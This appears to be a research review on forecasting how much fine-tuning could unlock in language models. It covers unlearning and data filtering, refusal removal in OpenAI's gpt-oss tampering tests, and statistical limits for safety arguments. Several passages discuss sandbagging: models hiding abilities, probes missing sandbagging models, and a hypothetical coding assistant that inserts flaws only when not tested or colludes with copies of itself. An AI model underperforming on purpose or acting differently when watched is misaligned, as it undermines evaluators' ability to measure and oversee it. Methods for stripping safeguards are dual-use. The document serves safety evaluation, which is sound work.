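O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the full data and some on data filtered to remove documents on biology that could bear on weapons. The stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of pretraining documents. They applied circuit breaking to some of the models trained on the full data. This method changes a model's internal vectors on dangerous text so that they no longer resemble the original ones. They tested all the models on harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

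Before any attack, the two safeguards worked about equally well. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions, and filtering gave slightly lower scores when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

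This lets evaluators distinguish the two with a short fine-tuning run on harmless text, without using dangerous examples. It also makes the pair a natural test for a representation score. The models share an architecture and most of their training data, so a score could not separate them by size or general quality. A good score, computed before fine-tuning, would be higher for the circuit-broken model.

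The filtered models' resistance still doesn't set a limit on what an adversary could achieve. The models could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, and no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a prompt.

Fine-tuning on relevant text can also teach a model the facts it is supposed to have lost, so recovery doesn't prove that it still had them. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had a model unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If it could recall the facts it wasn't retrained on, they must still have been in its weights.

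For three unlearning methods applied to facts from pretraining, the retrained model reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived unlearning, although the 88 per cent figure slightly overstates how much, because the questions have four options and guessing gets a quarter right. For example, if the original model scored 60 per cent after retraining, the unlearned model would score about 53, which is 79 per cent of the original's advantage over guessing.

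In a further test, Deeb and Roger made sure that hidden facts remained in the weights. They taught a model randomly generated birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. Then they froze that half and trained the second half to hide some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden ones fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on other hidden birthdays brought it back to 83 per cent.

Probes may miss such knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that probes get low accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, a method that disturbs the internal vectors on dangerous text, even though people can still extract the knowledge with clever prompts. The knowledge is in the weights, but a probe can no longer read it from the disturbed vectors. Circuit breaking works similarly. A transferability score computed from those vectors would probably be low for both the filtered and the circuit-broken model,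 so it would miss the most important difference between them.

Measuring at another layer might help. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning hardly changed the representations in early and middle layers, with most of the change near the output. But O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking at six depths, from layer 5 to layer 30, which leaves few untouched layers to probe. Scores that use gradients, such as LEAD, might do better because they don't depend only on the representations, but nobody seems to have tried them on these models.

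A probe can also suggest that knowledge remains when it doesn't. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested image classifiers that never recognised a class after unlearning it. In several of them, a linear probe could still pick out the class. The knowledge may have survived, but features learned from other classes can also distinguish a class the model has never seen. For example, a network trained on cats, deer and horses might well have features that distinguish dogs. Comparing the classifiers with a network trained without the class from the start helps separate the two explanations, and the paper includes such a network as a baseline.

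### Forecasting how easily a model relearns

Researchers can study something close to the forecasting problem with unlearned models, by measuring a model first and then fine-tuning it to see how quickly the lost knowledge returns. The simplest possible predictor is the distance between the model's weights before and after unlearning. If unlearning changed the weights only slightly, a small amount of fine-tuning might reverse the change.

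There is some evidence that a removed capability is harder to relearn when removing it changes the model's weights more. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate an unlearned one and found that more scrambling made relearning harder. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compared three methods for removing toxic language, and the one that changed the weights most was also the most resistant to relearning.

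In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) object that distance doesn't show which weights moved. Random damage also moves a model a long way, and may leave it useless without selectively removing the knowledge. They instead consider which weights fine-tuning can change. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input, so fine-tuning can't change a weight whose input is inactive on the training data. If unlearning changes weights whose inputs are active only on the forgotten material, fine-tuning on other text won't reverse it.

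Let $x^f_j$ be the typical activity of input $j$ on material to forget and $x^r_j$ its activity on material to keep. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

$$\mathcal F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j},\qquad \mathcal R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j},\qquad \text{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal F,D)-\cos(\mathcal R,D)$$

where $D$ contains the squared change in each weight and the cosine measures how far two lists of numbers have the same pattern.

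In an example with two weights of size 1, the first has activities of 4 on material to forget and 1 on material to keep, and the second has the reverse. Changing only the first weight gives a score of 0.94. Changing both equally gives a score of zero, however large the change.

Chen and colleagues tested both forecasts on 30 unlearned versions of Llama models with one and three billion weights. After unlearning facts about fictitious authors, the models were trained on a mixture of the forgotten material and other material. A perfect forecast would have a Spearman correlation of −1 with the amount relearned. The correlation was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for FRAG. When models made with Chen and colleagues' own unlearning method, which builds on the same idea, were excluded, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74.

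In the larger model, a pruning method that sets selected weights to zero moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as a method called NPO but allowed slightly more relearning. So distance may help predict relearning when comparing different strengths of one method, as in the scrambling experiment, but fail when comparing different methods.

FRAG has a similar weakness. It clearly separates methods that change a few selected weights from methods that make small changes throughout the model, but Chen and colleagues say it ranks the second group only coarsely. In their published averages for the smaller model, it puts the four methods in that group in exactly the reverse of the correct order. Both FRAG and distance also require the original weights, which a developer has but someone who downloads only the unlearned model usually doesn't.

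Work on the similarity of representations is less advanced. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares a model's representations before and after unlearning. It links small changes to forgetting that is easy to reverse, and large, lasting changes to permanent loss. This comparison could fail for the same reason as distance, since a ruined model also has very different representations.

Similarity between an unlearned model and one retrained without the data is also hard to interpret. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) found that separate retraining runs of one small image network produced quite different representations. An unlearned network could match the retrained network used as the reference as closely as another retrained network did, or slightly better, so a high similarity score didn't show that unlearning had worked.

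*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies the narrower question of which harmless-looking data will bring forgotten answers back. It compares the vectors that the frozen unlearned model produces for the forgotten questions with those it produces for candidate training sets. Training on sets with more similar vectors restored more of the answers. Questions phrased like the forgotten ones were more effective than questions on the same topic, partly because unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard phrasing of the answers. An evaluator could use this comparison to choose which data to try first, but not to estimate how much fine-tuning could unlock.

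### Whether artificial locks are too easy to open

The main objection to these experiments is that an ability hidden on purpose may be much easier to restore than one hidden naturally. A password lock could be a simple rule added on top of an ability the model already uses whenever the password appears. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they had often trained their models specifically to do the hidden task well. A real model might have the pieces of an ability without ever having put them together. Taylor and colleagues warn that their success with one demonstration may not carry over to models that conceal an ability for reasons of their own.

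A small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues partly answers this objection. They trained models with 18 million weights to apply simple functions to short lists of numbers. Some models learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together from random weights. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still only a small number of demonstrations. Models locked with more data were also harder to unlock. The objection is therefore right that a deeper lock is harder to remove, at least for this toy task, but the experiment gives no evidence that it makes an ability unrecoverable.

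Deeb and Roger found that facts a model learned through fine-tuning can be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Two of their three unlearning methods left less than 35 per cent of the original accuracy on birthdays learned through fine-tuning, which is close to complete removal because guessing gives 25 per cent. The same methods failed to remove facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Anyone who tested unlearning only on facts added by fine-tuning would then overestimate how well it works on natural knowledge.

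Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public, so they could check what the models had read. For rare facts, a linear probe on the hidden states scored 84 per cent, while the models answered only 54 per cent of the questions correctly. These figures aren't quite comparable. The probe scored about 50 per cent on facts the largest model had never seen, which suggests that this is its chance level, whereas guessing on a multiple-choice question usually gets less. The result still suggests that models contain knowledge they don't express, even when nobody has hidden it. Ye and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models to see how much of this knowledge they would then express.

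Morris and colleagues raised a Qwen model's maths scores by training only 13 parameters, which is stronger evidence that small changes can bring out a natural ability. But nobody knows how good that model could have become, so a forecast that was too low might have looked right. The full ability of a locked model is known, but it was hidden artificially. Models made to unlearn something from pretraining are probably the best compromise, because their knowledge was acquired naturally and can be measured in the original model.

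## Fine-tuning tests of released models

Evaluators mostly need forecasts for models that developers release, but few developers have published what such a model can do after a determined attempt to fine-tune it for harm. The most detailed account is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, in which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release in August 2025.

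### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

An attacker with the weights of gpt-oss could train away its refusals and then train it further on dangerous tasks. Wallace and colleagues did both with the larger version to estimate the worst that someone could do with it in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI assumed an adversary who couldn't pretrain a comparable model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, good reinforcement-learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. These assumptions amount to a stated budget $b$, which most fine-tuning studies lack. OpenAI trained with its own reinforcement-learning methods, which few attackers could match.

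They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology tests used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse.

Fine-tuning easily cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Wallace and colleagues show most of the other before-and-after scores only in charts. The clearest change was on long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20 per cent. The fine-tuned model stayed below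 the expert baseline of 54 per cent on finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had added training data for that skill.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

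Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The team trained the model on 264 security exercises that involve finding a hidden string, then tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, no model solved anything without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and a method that lets the model choose among several next steps added at most four points.

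A forecast based on repeated attempts might have predicted a larger gain. Wallace and colleagues described the model's success within $k$ attempts by

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate of one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that tend to fail together. With $p$ at 1 per cent, 367 independent attempts ($\alpha=1$) would succeed 97 per cent of the time, but with $\alpha$ at 0.5 they would succeed only 18 per cent of the time. From the fitted curve, the team estimated that 367 attempts per exercise would solve 75 per cent of the professional set. This suggests that reinforcement learning had plenty of occasional successes to build on. But the training used easier exercises, so it never reinforced successes on the professional ones. The result therefore doesn't refute the pass@k forecast, though it does show that an attacker also needs suitable problems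 to train on.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't significantly advance them. The fine-tuned versions scored below o3 overall, and on most of OpenAI's biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss without browsing. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

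Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, so their comparison underestimated what the others could do and probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add. The comparison was cautious in that respect, but they warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly ahead of the last. The absolute level of capability therefore matters too, and their test gives only a minimum for it. They say that more varied data, better surrounding software or further pretraining might have produced a more capable model.

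### What the result depended on besides the weights

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. The elicitation gap is a difference between scores measured under the same test conditions, so isolating the effect of fine-tuning requires giving the original model the browser too.

A transferability score can't account for web browsing, because the frozen model's vectors for a set of questions are the same whether or not an attacker later connects the model to the web, and they contain no information about which pages it would find. Recording the vectors while the original model browses wouldn't solve this, since a fine-tuned model might search for different things.

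The browser made little difference in cybersecurity, where even after training the model didn't try to use it in 74 per cent of cases and found something helpful in only 4 per cent. Many failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools, guessing answers too early and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. A probe that found the relevant security knowledge in the model's representations could therefore have led an evaluator to expect too much from fine-tuning.

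The training environment also affects what a model learns from fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions to the exercises, because otherwise the model could have earned its rewards by looking up the answers. A team that left those websites open might have ended up with a model that had learned little besides searching for solutions. Any forecast computed only from the starting weights would have been the same for both teams.

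Wallace and colleagues also forecast an elicitation gap without using representations. They didn't fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks. They expected little gain because the model had already trained on many software and research tasks. They give the same reason for the small gain in cybersecurity, which at least makes the forecast plausible. It suggests that evaluators should record how much reinforcement learning a model has had on similar tasks before trying anything more complicated. But they tested self-improvement only on the released model and the version without refusals, so the forecast has not been checked.

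They also considered whether a gap might come from missing pretraining data. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores. After being trained not to refuse, the two models did about equally well on biology. The researchers suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little in the short term by adding such data back. This may not hold for a model whose developer removed nearly all of the dangerous material, as in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

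### How often developers publish such tests

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models released between January and October 2025. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests in which the developer tampered with the model. They found no such tests reported for any of the image and video models they examined. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, and the count doesn't cover models released later.

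Developers of closed models could run the same tests, since they have the weights. A former OpenAI employee's post from about 2025, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and found limited evidence that it was doing so. A commenter replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because users keep building better software around it.

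Some developers of open-weight models have since become more careful about cybersecurity. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with outside security partners. That is enough time for some fine-tuning, but the delay isn't evidence that the evaluation included any.

Even when developers run tests, the results may be hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that there is no standard test of resistance to tampering. Their own experiments measure how easily a model loses its refusals, which is weak evidence of how much dangerous ability it could gain.

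### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing its weights in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

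| Model | Tasks solved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the removed material | 90.5 |

The released model's demonstrated capability on this test is 81 per cent. None of the figures is its score after someone else fine-tunes it, so its elicitable capability may well be unknown. The score of the version trained with the removed material suggests that a developer with Moonshot's data and budget could reach at least 90.5 per cent. An attacker who collected similar material might recover some or all of the missing 9.5 points.

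How hard that would be probably depends on which stage of training Moonshot changed. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers from the models' sizes that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, removing material from the later stage would leave whatever the base had learned in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues found strong resistance to fine-tuning when they filtered the pretraining data, so their result may not apply here.

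The size of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro would deter some attackers. Its download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would fill the memory of 35 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the extra memory that training needs. Casper and colleagues describe fine-tuning that costs tens of dollars, which isn't realistic for a model of this size. But the model's size limits who could fine-tune it more than what they could achieve by doing so.

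The same figures give a rare estimate of a large natural elicitation gap in K3. Constantin describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. If Moonshot tested both models under the same conditions, further training could raise K3's score from 33.3 to 90.5 per cent, a gap of at least 57 points with Moonshot's budget. K3's low score doesn't seem specific to Moonshot's test, since NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on a different test of writing exploits.

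K3's weights are public, so researchers could compute a representation score on it for exploit-writing and several other tasks, then check whether the score predicted which tasks improved most in K3.1 Pro. One pair of models wouldn't be enough to validate a method, but this test would be closer to the real problem than ranking image classifiers is.

### A forecast from compute alone

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* provides another baseline that a representation score has to beat, a cruder forecast based on pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the sparse-autoencoder score) base this forecast on the scores of open-weight models after post-training, meaning all training after pretraining.

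For each of six benchmarks and each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models don't exceed. They didn't use the highest score because a few outliers could have determined it. The estimate follows an S-shaped curve:

$$q(z)=y_0+\frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+\beta z)}}$$

where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining. The curve rises from $y_0$ towards $y_0+L$, so it can level off below 100 per cent.

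They fit the curve by penalising the distance between its value $q$ and each model's score $y$. The penalty is $0.98\,(y-q)$ for a model above the curve and $0.02\,(q-y)$ for one below it. A score above the curve is therefore penalised 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2 per cent of models lie above it. The actual fit uses a slightly smoothed version of this penalty.

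Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period, starting with those up to June 2024, and tested it on models from the next three months. The table gives the estimates for $10^{24}$ operations and how well the curves fit the later models.

| Benchmark | Attainable score (per cent) | On later models |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8 | too low in the earliest test |
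| BBH (mixed reasoning problems) | 70.0 | stable |
| MATH Level 5 (competition maths) | 53.9 | too low, and still rising |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.4 | stable |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 53.5 | stable |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 56.3 | stable |

On average, the share of later models below the curve differed from the intended 98 per cent by 2.2 percentage points. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points. These are errors in the share of models covered, not in the predicted score, so a small error does not make a forecast useful. For example, a useless forecast that every model would score 100 per cent would cover all of them and be off by only 2 points.

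The penalty used for fitting is a better guide because it also includes how far the curve lies above the models. On later models it averaged 0.0049 for the S-curve and 0.0062 for the flat line, so knowing the compute modestly improved the forecast, reducing the penalty by about a fifth. A forecast of 100 per cent would have a penalty of about 0.012 if the models averaged 40 per cent.

The maths results show that such a boundary can fall far below what later models reach. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Some of this rise may come from developers pretraining small models on more data, which the compute-based curve would partly account for. Zhang and colleagues describe their curves as estimates for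 current practice and say that a new training method could raise them.

They also compared the curves with the scores of models that had only been pretrained. These scores were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on maths and following instructions. So a model's score before post-training may be a fair guide to its potential on tests of knowledge, while tests of reasoning leave much more room for improvement. The pretrained scores also rose less consistently with compute than the attainable score did, and models trained with more compute quite often scored below those trained with less.

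The method would be difficult to apply to dangerous tasks because it needs scores from many models whose developers tried to do well on the task or a similar one, and few developers publicly train models to design pathogens. The best score among ordinary models would therefore be a poor estimate of what a model trained for the task could achieve. Cost is less of an obstacle, because selecting only the most informative models to test recovered nearly the same curves for about 20 per cent of the cost of testing them all.

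Because the forecast depends only on compute, the two versions of K3.1 Pro, with and without the cyberattack material, would get almost identical forecasts. So would a filtered and an unfiltered model of the same size. Measuring representations could help here, but to be worth the effort, a representation score would have to predict how far each model ends up above or below the compute-based forecast.

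### Short tests that predict other attacks

Fine-tuning results may also be useful forecasts themselves. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the results of inexpensive changes to a model's weights or internal vectors could predict what someone might get out of it with prompts alone. They used 65 versions of one Llama model that had unlearned knowledge of biology, and held out the prompt-based attacks to represent unforeseen attacks.

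Several of the weight-level tests correlated with the success of prompt-based attacks. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 model versions. The correlations were weaker for attacks that the UK AI Security Institute supplied and most of the researchers hadn't seen, but fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 versions. A developer of a closed model could therefore use a short fine-tuning run to get a cautious estimate of what users might extract through prompts.

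All 65 versions came from the same model with eight billion weights, and most were checkpoints from the same eight training runs, so they provide narrower evidence than 65 separate models would. In a similar experiment on refusals, with only nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation. The forecast also uses a stronger attack, a short fine-tuning run, to predict the results of a weaker one, prompting. Even if a short run recovers more than any prompt does, a longer run with better data could recover much more, so the short run can't replace a test like OpenAI's.

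## What an evaluator can conclude from a forecast

An evaluator can use a forecast to decide which models, checkpoints and tasks to fine-tune first. The forecast only has to rank them better than she could without it. She can also use a forecast to argue that a model would stay below a danger threshold if fine-tuned, so nobody needs to fine-tune it. That argument requires an upper limit she can trust, because without the fine-tuning she will never see a result that could prove the limit wrong.

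### Choosing what to fine-tune first

Suppose an evaluator has thirty tasks and enough compute to fine-tune the model on five. If she picks five at random, she has a one in six chance of including the task with the largest elicitation gap. If her forecasts have a Pearson correlation of 0.6 with the true gaps, and both are normally distributed, picking the five tasks with the highest forecasts raises that chance to roughly 60 per cent. She would still miss the largest gap fairly often, but because she makes no claim about the 25 tasks she didn't test, a bad forecast does less harm here than it would in a safety argument.

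She could also reserve one of her five runs for a task picked at random from those with low forecasts. This would occasionally catch a task that the method had ranked too low, and over time it would show how large the method's errors are.

The task with the largest gap between current and fine-tuned scores isn't always the most urgent. If the danger threshold is 60, a rise from 55 to 63 on one task matters more than a rise from 10 to 40 on another. To predict which tasks would cross the threshold, an evaluator needs forecasts in the units of the test, which most transferability scores don't provide.

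### A forecast of 48 and a threshold of 60

Suppose a model scores 35 on a test of how well it can exploit software flaws, and its developer has set the danger threshold at 60. A forecasting method predicts that the model would reach 48 after fine-tuning within a stated budget. On past models, the method's errors averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 10 points.

The forecast is 12 points below the threshold, or 1.2 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model has about an 11.5 per cent chance of exceeding 60. The 99 per cent upper limit, which only one in a hundred such models should exceed, is

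$$48+2.33\times 10\approx 71$$

This is well above 60, so the evaluator has to fine-tune the model. To clear the model with 99 per cent confidence, she would need a method with a typical error of no more than about 5 points (12/2.33).

| Typical error (points) | Chance of exceeding 60 (per cent) | 95 per cent limit | 99 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21 | 73 | 83 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 64 | 71 |
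| 7 | 4 | 59.5 | 64 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 56 | 59.6 |

An error of 5 points is a demanding target. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50 has a standard error of 5 points from luck alone, so even a perfect forecast of the model's ability would typically miss the measured score by about that much. The target also implies a very high correlation between forecasts and final scores. If past models' final scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a typical error of 10 points corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.75, and a typical error of 5 points to 0.94. Kang and colleagues found rank correlations that high between pass@64 and the results of reinforcement learning, but only among copies of the same model on maths.

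The normal distribution can't be exactly right either. It implies a 10 per cent chance that the model ends below 35, a score an adversary could get by not fine-tuning at all. The upper tail matters more, and sudden jumps in ability could make it much fatter. If the evaluator knew only the mean and standard deviation of the errors, the chance of exceeding 60 could be as high as 41 per cent. Even if the errors were normal, the uncertainty from estimating those two figures from just ten past models would raise the 99 per cent limit from 71 to about 78.

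Small risks also add up when a developer relies on many forecasts. If each forecast has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a developer that clears 30 combinations of task and checkpoint has a 26 per cent chance of at least one mistake.

### Limits that assume no particular distribution

Conformal prediction lets an evaluator set an upper limit on a new model's score after fine-tuning without assuming that forecast errors follow a particular distribution. For each of $n$ past models, she subtracts the forecast from the score the model reached after fine-tuning. She then adds the largest of these errors to the new model's forecast to get the limit.

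Suppose the new model is comparable with the past ones, in the sense that its error is equally likely to take any place in the order of all $n+1$ errors. The chance that its error is the largest is then $1/(n+1)$, so the limit holds with a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 19 past models, the evaluator can guarantee a level of 95 per cent, and with 99 she can guarantee 99 per cent. With fewer models than a level requires, she can't guarantee it without assuming something about the shape of the distribution.

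For the model with a forecast of 48, the evaluator could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it would stay below the threshold only if none of the 19 past models had beaten its own forecast by more than 12 points. That would take luck with a method whose typical error is 10 points. If the errors were normally distributed, the largest of 19 would average about 18 points, which gives an upper limit of 66. The largest of 99 would average about 25 points, which gives a limit of 73.

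The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of past models she might have had. A particular set of 19 may happen to contain no large errors, so there is a 14 per cent chance that her limit would cover fewer than 90 per cent of comparable models. To be 95 per cent sure of covering at least 95 per cent of them, she would need 59 past models, and to be as sure of covering at least 99 per cent, she would need 299.

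The guarantee also averages over all new models, including those that the forecast doesn't clear. If 100 new models each have a 95 per cent limit, about five should exceed their limits. If the forecast clears only 20 models, and all five are among them, a quarter of the limits that the evaluator relied on are wrong.

### Why a new model may not be comparable

The public record probably doesn't contain 19 suitable models for any dangerous task, since few developers publish tampering tests. A developer could create more data by fine-tuning many checkpoints of one model, but the forecast errors would probably be similar across checkpoints, so 19 checkpoints would provide much less evidence than 19 separate models.

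New models also differ from old ones in ways that affect the gap. If a developer has already trained a model extensively on security exercises, further fine-tuning may add little. If the developer has filtered the pretraining data, the model may need much more fine-tuning to gain the capability than past models with similar scores did. Fine-tuning methods also improve, so results from two years ago may understate what the same budget can achieve today.

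A developer's most capable model is often also its largest, so it falls outside the size range of past models. The effect of fine-tuning can depend on size, as it did when researchers trained Qwen models on 29 worked solutions. Statisticians can give more weight to the past models that most resemble the new one, but no weighting of small models can replace data from a large one.

The problem is worse for a model that conceals its abilities. Researchers have made models that do this, but they have no collection of models that learned to do it on their own and whose full abilities later became known. Concealment could also change the representations the forecast uses. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, the probes completely missed one of the two sandbagging models.

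### Human adversaries and deployment inputs

Whether a forecast can support a safety argument also depends on what the argument is about. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most a model might do because something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour. For example, a coding assistant might fail to insert hidden flaws whenever it detects a test, then insert them competently in a company's real code.

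A forecast could support a human-bounding argument because it predicts what fine-tuning could unlock. If a red team fine-tuned the past models and had at least as much skill and labour as the adversary, a limit based on its results also applies to the adversary. Redwood Research restricts this argument to fixed conditions and recommends repeating evaluations as methods improve. The evaluator would also have to update her forecasts with results from newer methods. Updating helps a developer that keeps its weights secure and can restrict access later, but a developer can't take back weights it has already published.

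Generalization-bounding arguments use fine-tuning for another purpose, to remove whatever makes the model underperform. The developer argues that a model that would hold back on the test would also hold back during training, and that training would penalise and remove this behaviour. Redwood Research describes how either step can fail. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training, the model might hold back on only one of the other five, such as colluding with copies of itself. Training might also fail to remove the behaviour because it uses too few demonstrations or because human graders don't recognise the model's best work.

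A forecast supports this kind of argument much less than fine-tuning does, because fine-tuning can remove the concealment and a forecast only predicts what fine-tuning would do. Still, a forecast of 70 for a model that scores 35 would be a reason to look for concealment. Redwood Research counts a model's scores as evidence against sandbagging if they fit earlier trends and the model's general pattern of strengths. But a forecast of 37 for a model that scores 35 wouldn't rule out concealment, because the representations might be misleading too.

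In both arguments, the forecast replaces only the elicitation step. The developer still has to choose a test that represents the real danger and extrapolate from its score to actual harm. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's score on a set of security questions predicts its score on other questions from that set, but real attacks aren't drawn from any such set. Someone who correctly forecasts that a model will score below 60 may therefore still be wrong about whether it can help an attacker.

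### Has the gap become small?

When GPT-5 was new, some AI safety researchers argued that elicitation gaps had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, which would make forecasts less important. Developers now use large amounts of reinforcement learning, which should bring out most of what a model can easily do on the kinds of task it trained on, at least with a similar amount of computation per answer. Models may still underperform on messy tasks whose results are hard to check. As a conservative limit for those tasks, the researchers propose assuming that better elicitation could make a model as good at them as it already is at the tasks it trained on.

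This proposal doesn't require measuring representations, but it will often fail to clear a model. Suppose the model that scores 35 on exploiting flaws solves 80 per cent of ordinary programming tasks of similar difficulty. The assumption then gives a limit of 80, which is even less useful than the forecast's 71. The proposal would help mainly when the model is also weak at the tasks it has trained on. It also isn't clear how to match the difficulty of different tasks, such as debugging a program and planning an experiment.

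Critics reply that existing models have repeatedly turned out to be more capable than people thought. Most of GPT-3's known abilities were discovered after OpenAI released it, and companies have more incentive to train the next model than to study the last one. Not knowing a better way to elicit an ability today is weak evidence that nobody will find one in the next three years. With reasoning models, for example, further training brought out much more than developers had been getting.

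Another objection is that today's elicitation methods would probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems and may already be getting gradually worse. They could fail even if a model isn't deliberately concealing anything, so ruling out scheming wouldn't show that the methods still work. A rough limit might then be adequate for planning but not for a strong safety case.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's small gains from training gpt-oss on security exercises fit the claim that reinforcement learning leaves less for fine-tuning to bring out. But Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3 apparently raised its score on exploiting software flaws by at least 57 points, which is hard to reconcile with a generally small gap. The claim that performance on trained tasks sets a limit could still hold, since K3 may already have been much better at ordinary programming. Even researchers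 who think the gap has narrowed find it plausible that a decent effort could make models considerably more helpful for biological weapons, and that open-weight models are therefore more dangerous than they seem.

### What the EU code asks for

Developers that sign the European Commission's code of practice commit to using "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" in full evaluations. The code lists fine-tuning as only one example of how to do this, so it doesn't explicitly require fine-tuning in every case. But a developer that has to match what the relevant misusers could do could hardly defend a full evaluation of an open-weight model that left out fine-tuning. The Commission could enforce the legal rules behind the code from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

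A forecast would fit most easily into the lighter tests that developers run between full evaluations. The code exempts these tests from its elicitation standard, and their results can lead to a fuller assessment. A forecast could also help developers set the safety margin the code calls for between a model's assessed risk and the acceptable level. That margin has to reflect possible under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, and a published record of a method's forecasting errors would be good evidence about both.

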